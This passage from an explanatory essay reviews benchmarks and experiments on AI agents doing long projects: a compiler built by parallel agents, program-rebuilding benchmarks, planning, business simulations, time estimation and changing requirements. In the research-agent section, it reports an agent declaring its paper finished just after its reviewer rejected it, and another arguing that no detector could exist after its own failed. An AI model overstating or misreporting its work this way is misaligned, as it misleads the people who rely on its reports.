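The agents often set poor priorities and tended to stop before attempting the harder improvements. Greenblatt had to remind them which measures mattered most, nudge them to continue and tell them to clean up their code, though he had already asked for this in his instructions. He expected that 15 minutes of tips every day or so would help a lot, because agents often lost sight of the bigger picture and made mistakes that would be obvious to someone who barely knew the project. So the agents had some of the weaknesses that Newman would expect, but the loop and Greenblatt's reminders kept these from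 causing the work to fail.

### A C compiler in two weeks

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, Carlini describes an Anthropic experiment in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access. Their compiler is 100,000 lines long, passes 99% of most compiler test suites and can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

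The brief was to write a compiler from scratch that was compatible with GCC, the established open-source compiler, and could compile Linux. Carlini specified a few aspects of the design but not how to implement them. A simple scaffold started a new session whenever an agent finished one. There was no orchestrator, unlike in a project where planner agents divided up a web browser for other agents to build. Each agent usually took the "next most obvious" problem and left a file to tell the others it was working on it.

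This worked because the tests replaced much of the planning. When hundreds of separate tests are failing, they serve as a list of the remaining work, and the order matters little. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He found high-quality test suites, watched for the agents' mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so he set up stricter automatic checks on every change.

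Carlini's most revealing intervention came when the agents started on the Linux kernel. Compiling the kernel was one giant task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. He wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the kernel didn't work, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had compiled, and the agent could narrow it down further. This let the agents fix different bugs in different files.

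The agents got stuck when the work stopped dividing easily, and a person found a way to divide it. Cotra's argument depends on agents doing this themselves. This is only one case, though, and the scaffold gave the agents few ways to discuss the problem with each other. A scaffold with an orchestrator might have done better.

General progress clearly helped too. Carlini had given earlier models the same task. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any real large project. Even Opus 4.6 seemed close to its limit. Its compiler produced less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisation turned off, and relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the faults but did not fully succeed.

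Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler Clang, wrote an outside review of the result. According to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison, Lattner was generally impressed but compared it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might produce. Textbooks have explained the parts of a compiler and how they fit together for decades, so the agents had fewer large design decisions to make than they would with a new kind of product.

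### Rebuilding programs that already exist

An existing program is an even more exact specification, since the new version only has to behave in the same way. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, agents have to rebuild 25 programs without seeing their source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The work took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI and METR estimate that the job would take a person two to 17 weeks without AI assistance. The rebuilt program failed one of 2,001 tests, so the task does not count as solved under the benchmark's rules.

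According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Some of the original code was probably in the models' training data. But the models succeeded on several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they had memorised, so Epoch AI thinks memorisation does not explain most of the results.

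No person helps during a run, but the agent can run the original program with any input and see the output. It also has the documentation, a set of example tests, and a tool that scores its work against those tests at any time. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests to stop agents from storing the right answers. A solution has to pass every test.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) set a similar task but kept all the tests hidden. Agents again had the original program, which they could run but not read, and its documentation. None of the nine models fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. The strict scoring can't be the main reason for the failures, because the agents rarely passed even 95% of the tests.

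The visible tests might explain much of the difference between the two benchmarks, but the programs also differed, and ProgramBench included some huge ones. ProgramBench also limited each run to six hours and 1,000 steps, while one MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Still, most agents seem to have stopped well before the step limit. Opus 4.7 averaged 93 model calls and $3.81 per program. An agent that sees no failing tests may conclude that it has finished, much as Greenblatt's agents did.

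The agents could have made their own feedback by running the original program and their own version on the same input and comparing the results, as often as their budget allowed. Yang and colleagues point out that any behaviour a hidden test checks can be discovered by running the same command on the original program. But the agents had no list of the inputs worth trying. The researchers compare this to a developer who can ask a product manager what should happen in each case but has to know which questions to ask. *SpecFirst* (2026) proposes that agents work out the specification in a separate step before writing the program.

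ProgramBench also leaves every design decision to the agent, and some evidence suggests that models make these decisions poorly. They tended to put everything in one file, with longer functions than people write. When models had to use a different programming language from the original program's, all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, which suggests that they had not been choosing the language that suited them best. The tests only check what the program does, so they would not penalise a design that a human reviewer might reject.

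### Specification and feedback

These results are strong evidence that length alone is not the barrier. If an agent had a 12-hour half-life on every kind of work, it would have about a 1% chance of completing an 80-hour job, the low end of the estimate for gotree. Opus 4.7 almost completed that job. The roughly 20-fold difference from METR's horizons is too large to be noise, even if Greenblatt's estimate is off by a factor of several.

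The barrier is harder to identify because the huge tasks supplied two things that messy work often lacks: a specification of what the finished work must do, and feedback on whether the work so far does it. If agents mainly lack feedback, better tests or more careful self-checking could get them through long projects, as we would expect on the general-competence view. If they mainly lack a specification, someone has to do the scoping, and the results so far provide little evidence about whether agents can.

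Missing feedback seems to hurt performance even when the goal is clear, though the evidence only partly separates the effects of missing feedback and unclear goals. Agents did badly on the hidden-function tasks, which had clear goals but feedback that was hard to get. ProgramBench also suggests this, though choosing what to check is partly a matter of working out the specification.

Plentiful feedback is not always enough, however. Greenblatt also gave his agents an AI research task in which they had to improve something already well optimised, though results could be checked easily and with few resources. They made about as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas, choosing which to investigate and deciding how long to spend on each, and they spent most of their effort on small adjustments. Most lists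 of project skills include choosing what to pursue and dividing effort, but a shortage of good ideas could also hold an agent back on a short research task.

The missing case is a vague goal with good feedback. A version of MirrorCode could add it by giving some agents the usual program and documentation, and others only a paragraph about what users want. Half of each group could test their work, and all agents would have the same budget. The test tool would have to report only an overall score, because example tests would reveal part of the specification.

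## Planning, scoping and dividing effort

People often use "planning" for three different abilities, and someone can have one without the others. Suppose a programmer at a small company has 60 days to reduce the number of online customers who fill a basket and leave without paying. She could simplify the checkout page, add more ways to pay or make the pages load faster. Each would take 40 days to build properly, so she only has time for one. She estimates their chances of working at 40%, 30% and 20%.

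*Scoping* means setting the goal and limits of the work, for example by ignoring the mobile app and aiming to cut abandoned baskets from 70% to 60%. *Planning* means choosing the steps and their order, considering what each step makes possible later. For example, she has to count abandoned baskets before she changes anything, or she won't know whether a change helped. *Dividing effort* means splitting the 60 days between the options and deciding when to give up on one.

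If she immediately builds the most promising option, she has a 40% chance of success. But if a five-day trial could reveal whether an option would work, she could try all three in 15 days and have 45 left, which is enough to build one. If the options are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 66%.

An agent could run these trials on time and in a sensible order but still fail through a scoping mistake, because customers were actually leaving over delivery charges. Another could pick the right problem and plan the trials well, then spend 30 days trying to rescue the first option. A third might keep to five days per trial but forget to count abandoned baskets beforehand, so it couldn't tell whether the trials had helped.

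### Choosing the best-looking next step

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models can reason well about the next step without being able to plan. It treats step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, in which the agent scores each available action and takes the highest-scoring one.

Here is a small decision tree for the online shop, with gains in thousands of dollars a month:

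| First step | Gain from the first step | Possible gains from the second step | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify the old checkout page | 6 | 1 or 2 | 8 |
| Replace the payment system | 4 | 3 or 20 | 24 |

A greedy agent compares only the immediate gains, 6 for simplifying the page and 4 for replacing the payment system, so it simplifies the page and ends up with 8. An agent that looks one step further compares the totals, 8 and 24, and replaces the payment system. The greedy agent would make the same choice if the later gain from replacing the payment system were 2,000 instead of 20, so there is no limit to how much it can lose. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that whenever an agent scores one action above another, there is a problem of two or more steps in which the agent gets nothing and the best plan gets an arbitrarily large reward.

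Considering more options doesn't fully solve this. A beam search keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring partial plans. If it kept two, it would find the 24 here. But if two other first steps each scored 5, it would drop the payment system before evaluating the steps that follow.

The proof covers the worst case, and how far it applies to language models depends on what the score includes. If the score for replacing the payment system already included the later 20, the greedy agent would choose correctly. A model that reasons before it acts can factor later consequences into its choice. Looking ahead has a worst case too, since an agent that looks three steps ahead will miss a payoff at the fifth.

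The experiments are therefore more informative about models. Agents answered questions by following links in a network of facts, as someone might go from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. The network always contained a path to the answer. In the main diagnostic tests, the researchers kept the model (Llama 3.1 8B) and the scoring the same and varied only how the agent chose its steps. They also set traps, first steps that scored well but led somewhere bad. Greedy agents took the trap 56% of the time, beam search agents 72%, and agents that looked a little way ahead 24%. After a first mistake, the greedy agents recovered only 5% of the time.

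The methods performed equally well when the researchers forced every agent to take a correct first step, and all of them failed when every agent was forced into the trap. Most of the difference between the methods therefore came from the first choice.

The proposed method, FLARE, simulates several possible sequences, usually three steps long, and has a language model compare their outcomes. It uses the comparisons to re-rate the first steps, then the agent takes one step and repeats the process. With FLARE, agents took the trap 18% of the time and recovered from 30% of first mistakes. Across three sets of questions, average accuracy was 11 to 12 percentage points higher than with greedy choice. In one scaffold, on the set with the lowest scores, the small Llama model with FLARE got 73.9% right, while the much stronger GPT-4o choosing greedily got 68.6%.

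FLARE changes how an agent uses a model but not the model itself. The models could apparently recognise a good outcome once the scaffold made them compare outcomes, which suggests that they already had the ability and that their failure to use it can be corrected. Training may correct it too. On simulated household tasks, FLARE raised an ordinary agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%, but a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE. This near-tie counts against Wang and colleagues' view that the failure is a structural limit that better reasoning cannot remove.

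The traps also worked on questions that take only a few steps, so short tasks can exercise this kind of planning. What a long project might add is difficulty in predicting the consequences. An agent following links can find out exactly where each one leads, but Newman's team at Scalyr could not simulate several years of sales under each possible strategy. Searching through imagined futures helps less if the agent imagines them badly. (Some systems give the planning to a dedicated agent, which doesn't remove this problem.)

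### Two research questions and six days

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a much freer choice of direction. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a model that works with tables has changed. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation.

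Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each agent had web access, $3,000 of model credits and additional credits for renting processors. It had five days to work, later extended to six, and could check its spending and the time at any time.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Poor engineering wasn't the reason, since the agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines with almost no help. Their first ideas were also reasonable, according to the reviewers, and similar to the reviewers' own early approaches.

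The agents ran into trouble when they tested those ideas. They tried the most ambitious ones first, on small or artificial datasets, and gave up when the results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left.

The researchers had seen this in pilot runs and tried to prevent it by telling the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing. A second agent could end the exploration sooner if it judged the work sufficient, and both agents stopped early. Each then spent less than half of its model budget. One declared its paper finished seven hours before a deadline, shortly after its own reviewing agent rejected the draft again.

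Both agents reran experiments and added checks, but they responded to serious criticism mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started over. After its detectors failed, the agent working on tables argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agents had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged the negative conclusion. But a person in the same position might have returned to exploring while there was still plenty of time.

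The agents seem better at thinking of directions than at deciding how much testing each deserved. Greenblatt's agents had a similar weakness with priorities on a research task where results were easy to check. The retreat happened in the first few hours of a six-day project, so the weakness doesn't seem to appear only after days of work. An afternoon-long test might have revealed it, if it had given the agent several ideas and too little money to try them all properly.

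### Whether the scaffold was to blame

A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) objected that the experiment tests a model and a scaffold together. Budgeting, moving from exploration to a final approach, and calling in reviewers all depend partly on the scaffold. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also consider it unresolved how much the model and the scaffold each contribute to an agent's ability on long tasks.

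OpenClaw had a fault that crashed sessions. The researchers' repair reset the agent 14 times in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. They doubt this mattered much, because the run with far fewer resets failed in the same ways. The agents could also have started again with a clean context by creating a subagent, which they often did for other purposes.

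A rerun of the question about tables is more persuasive. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its developer's own scaffold, and a loop restarted the agent if it stopped before using up its budget. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the money trying out ideas, so it had little left when it began to test one at scale. According to Kirgis and colleagues, it again made no new contribution and ran experiments that were too small. They report that it did find a real dataset, whereas the first agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data.

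The loop stopped agents from quitting early, but they still divided their effort poorly. This is evidence that OpenClaw was not the only cause, though a scaffold that set aside money for each stage might still have helped. If so, agents could complete such projects without the models themselves getting better at dividing effort.

Two research questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The reviewers had spent months developing their own answers and knew that agents had written the papers. Some of the core team publicly hold that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence soon, and they acknowledge that this view could have influenced the study's design and their reading of the logs. Newman is a coauthor, so the study isn't fully independent support for his argument. The team published the reviews and most of the other materials so that outsiders can check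 its judgements, but withheld the logs and the agent's paper for the question that was still unpublished.

The coauthors disagree about what the agents lacked. Some think the agents weren't creative enough, and others think they became locked into an early belief. The second explanation would favour the general-competence view if better reasoning were enough to fix the problem. The experiment couldn't settle this because it had no shorter version of the same work for comparison.

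### A simulated company and a fixed rule

Feedback on a decision usually comes much later in business than in computer experiments. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has agents run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The score is the cash left at the end, and the run stops if the company goes bankrupt.

The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with large clients. Costs are immediate, but revenue depends on billing dates, and a fall in quality may become clear only when customers cancel. The agent can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales records, complaints and social media posts, while competitors improve and customers' tastes change.

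Much of the work is dividing effort, because there are 26 groups of customers and each responds differently to each kind of advertising. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 put 88% of its development spending into improvements for particular groups, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in all three runs. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also predicted their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three weak models. These comparisons don't show that targeting or forecasting caused the better results, since the stronger models probably did many other things better.

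Only three of the 16 models finished any run with more than $1 million. Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol's with $11.3 million and Opus 4.8's with $2.4 million. Each went bankrupt in at least one of its three runs, and Sol did so in two. A simple rule that never calls a language model finished with $15.8 million, more than any of them.

Earlier results were quite different. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported $47.15 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5, all above the rule. In the revised paper, GPT-5.5's best run ends with about $33,000. With changes this large and only three runs per model, the exact ranking doesn't mean much.

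### What the rule's victory means

The rule keeps prices and usage limits fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts the company's computing capacity to recent use. It doesn't plan as it goes, but Chen and colleagues found its settings by trying different combinations in the simulator and keeping the best. Trying 100 combinations, for example, would have given them 50,000 simulated days of experience, while an agent had 500 days and no practice runs. A real company couldn't use this method because it can't launch the same product 100 times. The rule's designers had also done part of the scoping by deciding which few things it should control.

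The rule's victory casts doubt on how much the benchmark tests changing a plan. A company that chose a good strategy at the start and barely reconsidered it would beat every agent, so an agent with a low score may just have failed to find a good strategy. The result doesn't show that running a company is easy, or that agents plan worse than a person would on a first attempt. The test still leaves plenty of room for better planning. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate the highest possible result at $2.2 billion, about 140 times what the rule earned.

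In a 50-day version of the simulation, no model tested finished with more money than it started with. If agents struggle even over 50 days, the length of the full simulation can't be the whole problem, but this result may not show that they struggle, because a new company has to spend money before it earns any and it isn't clear how much profit a good strategy could make in that time. The scaffold also mattered. Fable 5 and Sol both did worse in their developers' own coding scaffolds, where they took far fewer actions per simulated day.

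Three newer models have beaten a fixed rule in a related test. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight companies in one market for 500 days, so each agent also had to respond to its rivals. Each company's score was the change in the value of its cash and stock. Over 24 results each, GPT-6 Astra gained an average of $117,000, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. The rule lost $47,000, and the other five models lost more.

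This comparison is fairer in one respect, because the researchers had chosen the rule in a separate search over 75 simulated worlds, but they had tuned it for nine companies rather than eight. Qwen's gain was small, and its average turned negative in some repeated runs. The results for Astra and Sol are stronger evidence that some agents can now adjust a business over many months of simulated time. Yan and colleagues found that Astra repeatedly cut stock and unused capacity, while Sol spent more on marketing and expansion, then shrank the company when demand weakened. The general-competence view predicts this kind of improvement, but the developers may have trained their models on similar simulations.

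### Estimating how long work will take

To divide its time sensibly, an agent has to know roughly how long each part of a project will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models to estimate how long each of 68 short tasks would take, then timed the tasks. The typical estimate was 6.1 times too long for GPT-5, a 2025 model, and 3.6 times too long for GPT-4o. Two small open models tended to guess too low, and their guesses had no clear relationship to the actual times.

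GPT-5 also seemed to estimate duration from difficulty. In 11 pairs of tasks where the harder task was quicker, it correctly picked the slower one only twice. On six longer tasks with tools, such as building a landing page, duration estimates were off by a factor of five to ten.

Newer agents' time estimates are better but still rough. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three agents on 222 tasks, ranging from exam questions to automated research. The agents' forecasts were typically off by a factor of 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. Most were too high, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. But the forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, so the agents could broadly tell long tasks from short ones.

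Overestimating how long work will take can lead an agent to abandon projects it has time to finish. Sol's forecasts were about three times too long on average. An agent with that bias would expect the 40-day improvement to the shop to take 120 days, and might abandon it for something smaller. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that their agents left time unused because they didn't realise how much they could do in a few hours. That is consistent with Sol's overestimates, but it doesn't explain why Sol ran out of money with days to spare.

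Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Fable 5.1 worked 1.9 times longer on the same task, while Astra worked 12.1 times longer. Most of the difference remained when the researchers ran Fable 5.1 and Astra in each other's scaffolds on some of the tasks, so the scaffold isn't the main explanation, at least for this ability.

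An agent can keep to a schedule without dividing its effort well. The researchers examined 49 runs in which Astra had finished an agentic task on time. Near the end, it was still making progress in 11 runs, was rechecking earlier work in 24, and had put itself to sleep in 14 after apparently finishing. Much of the extra time may have had no good use, since nearly two-thirds of tasks got the same score with the longest requested time as with the shortest.

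Forecasting and keeping time also seem to be separate skills, since Fable 5.1 made the most accurate forecasts but was by far the worst at working for the time requested. Neither skill is specific to long projects, because the gap already appears in tasks that take a few minutes. Most short tests don't require an agent to predict or control its time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that models may learn to control it from training that emphasises instructions about duration. If ordinary training on short tasks doesn't teach this, the transfer claim would be true of keeping time even though the exercise claim is false.

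## Unstated and changing requirements

A sales manager asks an agent to build a tool that reports each region's sales every month. The agent builds exactly that, but the tool turns out not to be what the company needs. This can happen in three ways, and each requires something different from the agent.

The manager may have an *unstated requirement*, one she didn't mention because everyone in her department knows it. For example, her company might subtract a refund from the month of the original sale rather than the month of the return. The agent has to notice that its instructions don't cover refunds, then ask her or infer the rule from old reports.

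The company may also switch in week three from budgeting by region to budgeting by product line, which is a *changed requirement*. Asking questions early would not have helped, because the original instructions were correct at the time. The agent has to find and revise everything in the finished work that depends on regions, while keeping the refund rule, which still applies. This is easier if the agent made the grouping a setting instead of writing "region" into every part of the program.

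An *undiscovered requirement* is one that nobody knows about until part of the work is done. After a month, usage records show that shop managers open the report only to see which products are about to sell out. They need a warning when stock runs low. If the agent had asked them in week one, they would have sincerely said that they wanted a sales report. The agent has to recognise that the goal is wrong and propose another, much as Newman's team did when it changed Scalyr's strategy.

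### Instructions that arrive in pieces

To measure how much the timing of a requirement matters, an experiment has to keep the work the same. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, did this with 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, including tasks such as writing Python functions, querying databases and solving school maths problems. In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. The researchers split each instruction into pieces, starting with the general request (in this case, how long it will take Jay to be ready) and adding roughly one fact at a time.

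Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original, a single message listing all the pieces, and a conversation in which a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer, so the model could try more answers in this form than in the others.

With all the pieces in one message, the models' scores were 95% of their scores on the originals, so the rewording did little harm. In conversation, they scored 39% lower than on the originals. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on Python functions and from 93% to 46% on database queries.

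The ten attempts also show whether the models lost ability or reliability. Laban and Hayashi took the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, which is close to its best attempt, as its aptitude. They took the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles as its unreliability. On average, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst attempts at the same instruction differed by about 50 points. The models could still solve most of the problems, then, but did so much less consistently. (The measure of aptitude is generous, because a lucky guess about a missing detail counts as a success.)

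Models often gave a complete answer too early, filling the gaps with guesses that they then relied on. A model that knows only that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60 might answer three hours. When it learns about the melting, it should start again and get five. Two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were tested with different numbers of pieces. For both, splitting an instruction across just two messages caused a large drop in performance, and splitting it further made little difference.

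Repeating all the pieces in a final message helped, but only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% in ordinary conversations, 76.6% with the final reminder, and 90.9% when it read the same list first. The model had all the facts in one message in the last two cases, so the 14-point difference between them probably comes from the conversation before the reminder. Earlier mistakes did similar harm in the addition experiment.

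The experiment tests only part of what handling unstated requirements involves. The user volunteered every missing fact, so a model didn't have to notice that anything was missing. It only had to avoid committing to a guess too soon. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also warns against treating 39% as an estimate for coding agents, because the models had no tools, compiler feedback or files to maintain. The loss could be smaller for an agent, since a failed test may expose a wrong guess, or larger, since the guess may have shaped the plan and much of the code before the correction arrives.

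### Asking for what is missing

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether coding agents ask for missing information. They took 500 issues (bug reports or change requests) from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and had a language model write vaguer versions that left out details such as error messages. Agents worked from the full issue, from the vague one alone, or from the vague one with instructions to question a simulated user who had the full text.

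When models were given vague issues and had to ask for the missing details, Claude Sonnet 4 did 89% as well as it did on the full issues. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did up to 80% as well as it did on the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Asking improved results by up to 74% over working from the vague issue alone.

Agents were worse at deciding when to ask. In a second experiment, they were randomly given either the full or the vague issue and could choose whether to ask questions. Without explicit encouragement, they almost never did. Even when told that questions were critical to success, Sonnet 4 asked none for 18% of the vague issues, though it asked unnecessary questions for only 3% of the full ones. The researchers counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, because agents that didn't ask early rarely asked later.

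Qwen 3 Coder performs about as well as Sonnet 4 on the ordinary benchmark, but it never asked a question within those three turns, however strongly the instructions encouraged it. When asking was compulsory, it asked about six questions per issue, compared with Sonnet 4's four, and got slightly more information. It could therefore ask useful questions, but did so only when required. It may have detected the gaps and continued anyway. Either way, the weakness appeared at the start of a single issue, so it can't be a result of long work.

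A good question is also one that the agent can't answer for itself. The Sonnet models explored the code first and asked mainly about things they couldn't learn from it, such as how the program should behave. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a user might not know. In the sales example, an agent can see in the database that each refund has its own date, but it may need to ask the manager which month the refund belongs to. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which missing details most affect success and uses the results to train models to ask better questions.

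### Changes before and after the work begins

When a requirement changes, an agent has to work out which instructions still apply and then revise what it has already built. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the first problem. Agents received the same code and the same final requirements, but the history of the request varied, and they saw all of it before they started. In one task, the program had to raise an error if a required password or key was missing, and return a default if the missing one was optional. One version of the request stated both rules at once. Another first asked for the old behaviour and then replaced it with these rules.

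On average, the history made almost no difference. Agents met the requirements in 78.8% of runs when they got them directly and in 78.7% across the four other histories. But Wu and colleagues emphasize that in 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct request and had valid results for all four other histories, it failed with at least one of those four.

That may be mostly chance. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every run, whatever the history, would fail at least one of four runs 34% of the time. The history with the most failures (19) only repeated the same requirements, while the history that replaced an old rule had eight. The researchers acknowledge that runs vary randomly and don't attribute the failures to revision itself. Five tasks are too few to rule out a modest effect, but these agents seem able to work out which requirements apply when they haven't built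 anything yet.

Revising existing work looks harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programs to write, each in three to eight rounds, for a total of 196 rounds. In each round, the agent received a new specification and the code from the round before, but not the earlier conversation. One program, a search tool for source code, handles only Python files and simple text patterns at first, then two more languages, then patterns based on the code's structure. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every function will have a lot to rewrite when the other languages are added.

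None of the 15 models completed a program. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test in 14.8% of rounds. Across models, the pass rate on core tests, which check what the specification explicitly asks for, fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end.

The earlier code might contain faults that still cause tests to fail, or it might be so badly organised that new features are hard to add. For GPT-5.5, old faults explain only a small part of the failure. It passed all the new tests in 55 rounds (28.1%), and in 29 of those it also passed all the old tests. The other 26 failed only on earlier requirements, out of 167 failed rounds in total. In the remaining 141, some of the new work was wrong.

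The code became worse organised. The share of the program's complexity in functions that were already complex grew in 77% of runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-maintained projects. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid bloated code, that share fell from 49% to 21%, but the model passed all the new tests in fewer rounds (24.0%) than without the instruction. The instruction may have distracted the agent from the features, and tidy code can still have a design that is hard to extend.

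Later rounds may also ask for harder features, so the results don't show whether agents fail because of the change or because of their earlier code. Giving agents a well-designed solution to round three and asking for round four would show how much their own code contributes to their failures. Orlanski and colleagues avoid replacing an agent's code because they want early decisions to have consequences. Giving agents the complete final specification at the start would show how much of the failure comes from the difficulty of the program.

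### Whether stronger models lose less

Unstated and changed requirements can cause trouble even in work that takes minutes, so short tasks sometimes exercise the skills needed to handle them. If the general-competence view is right, these failures should also diminish as models improve at ordinary tasks, but the evidence for that is mixed.

In the 2025 experiment, models that did better with complete instructions still lost almost as large a share of their score when the instructions came in pieces. The small Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5% of its original score, and the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5%. Two models that reason before answering did no better. Laban and his team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on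 Python tasks. METR's time horizons for leading models grew several-fold over roughly the same period. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but progress on handling instructions given in pieces looks slow.

Other tests also show a loss, though they provide less evidence about its cause. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Chat does worse over several messages than in a single one. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on second follow-ups. But the follow-ups were different requests, and the model judging the answers couldn't see the results of earlier tool calls, so the scoring may explain some of the drop.

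Researchers disagree about the remedy. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that larger models alone won't solve the problem, and adds a second component that turns the user's messages into explicit instructions. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) instead trained models to respond to an instruction given in pieces much as they had responded to the complete instruction. Models that are small by current standards, with three to 14 billion parameters, reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance. A second component therefore doesn't seem necessary, at least on tasks like these.

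This result gives some support to the transfer claim, because training on complete instructions apparently hadn't taught the models to handle incomplete ones. But fairly small models learned to do so from short conversations, without a stronger model to teach them or any practice on long projects, which favors the opposing view. Qwen 3 Coder's failure to ask questions could likewise reflect what its developers rewarded, and Sonnet 4 was better than Sonnet 3.5 at both deciding when to ask and using the answers. A forecaster who extrapolates from well-specified tasks may be too optimistic about current agents, but developers might close much of the gap quickly if they trained for it.

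### When nobody knows the requirement yet

In each of these experiments, somebody knew the full requirements before the agent started, so none tests a requirement that nobody had yet discovered. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) fixes the specification in advance and controls when the agent learns each part. *SpecFirst* has agents probe an existing program for behaviour that its documentation omits, but the program already implements that behaviour. Even in CEO-Bench, where the market shifts, the goal remains to end with as much cash as possible.

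The usual definition of a task may be part of the reason. In their survey of research on long tasks, Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state with a way to check that it has been reached. By that definition, the shop managers' problem isn't a task until someone discovers that they need stock warnings.

Undiscovered requirements therefore support the separate-skills view better. A short task usually ends when the agent delivers the result, before anyone has used it, so the agent gets little practice at learning from use that it has been solving the wrong problem. The evidence that agents can learn to handle instructions given in pieces doesn't help much here, because there is no complete instruction to learn from.

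A benchmark could still test this ability by using simulated shop managers who ask for a sales report and answer every question honestly, but don't know what they will need. Once they have the tool, they look only at products about to sell out. The agent would be scored on how often the shops run out of stock, and it could improve its score only by releasing an early version, examining how the managers use it and proposing something else. A month of simulated use can take seconds, so an agent might finish the whole test within an hour.

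## Judging when work is good enough

Suppose the agent building the monthly sales report has a version that runs, but it takes 40 seconds to load, one chart is ugly, and the figures are off by a few dollars for shops that closed mid-month. The agent has to decide whether to deliver the report or keep working. Judging that work is *good enough* means deciding, without an external check that settles the matter, that the work meets its purpose and that further effort isn't worthwhile.

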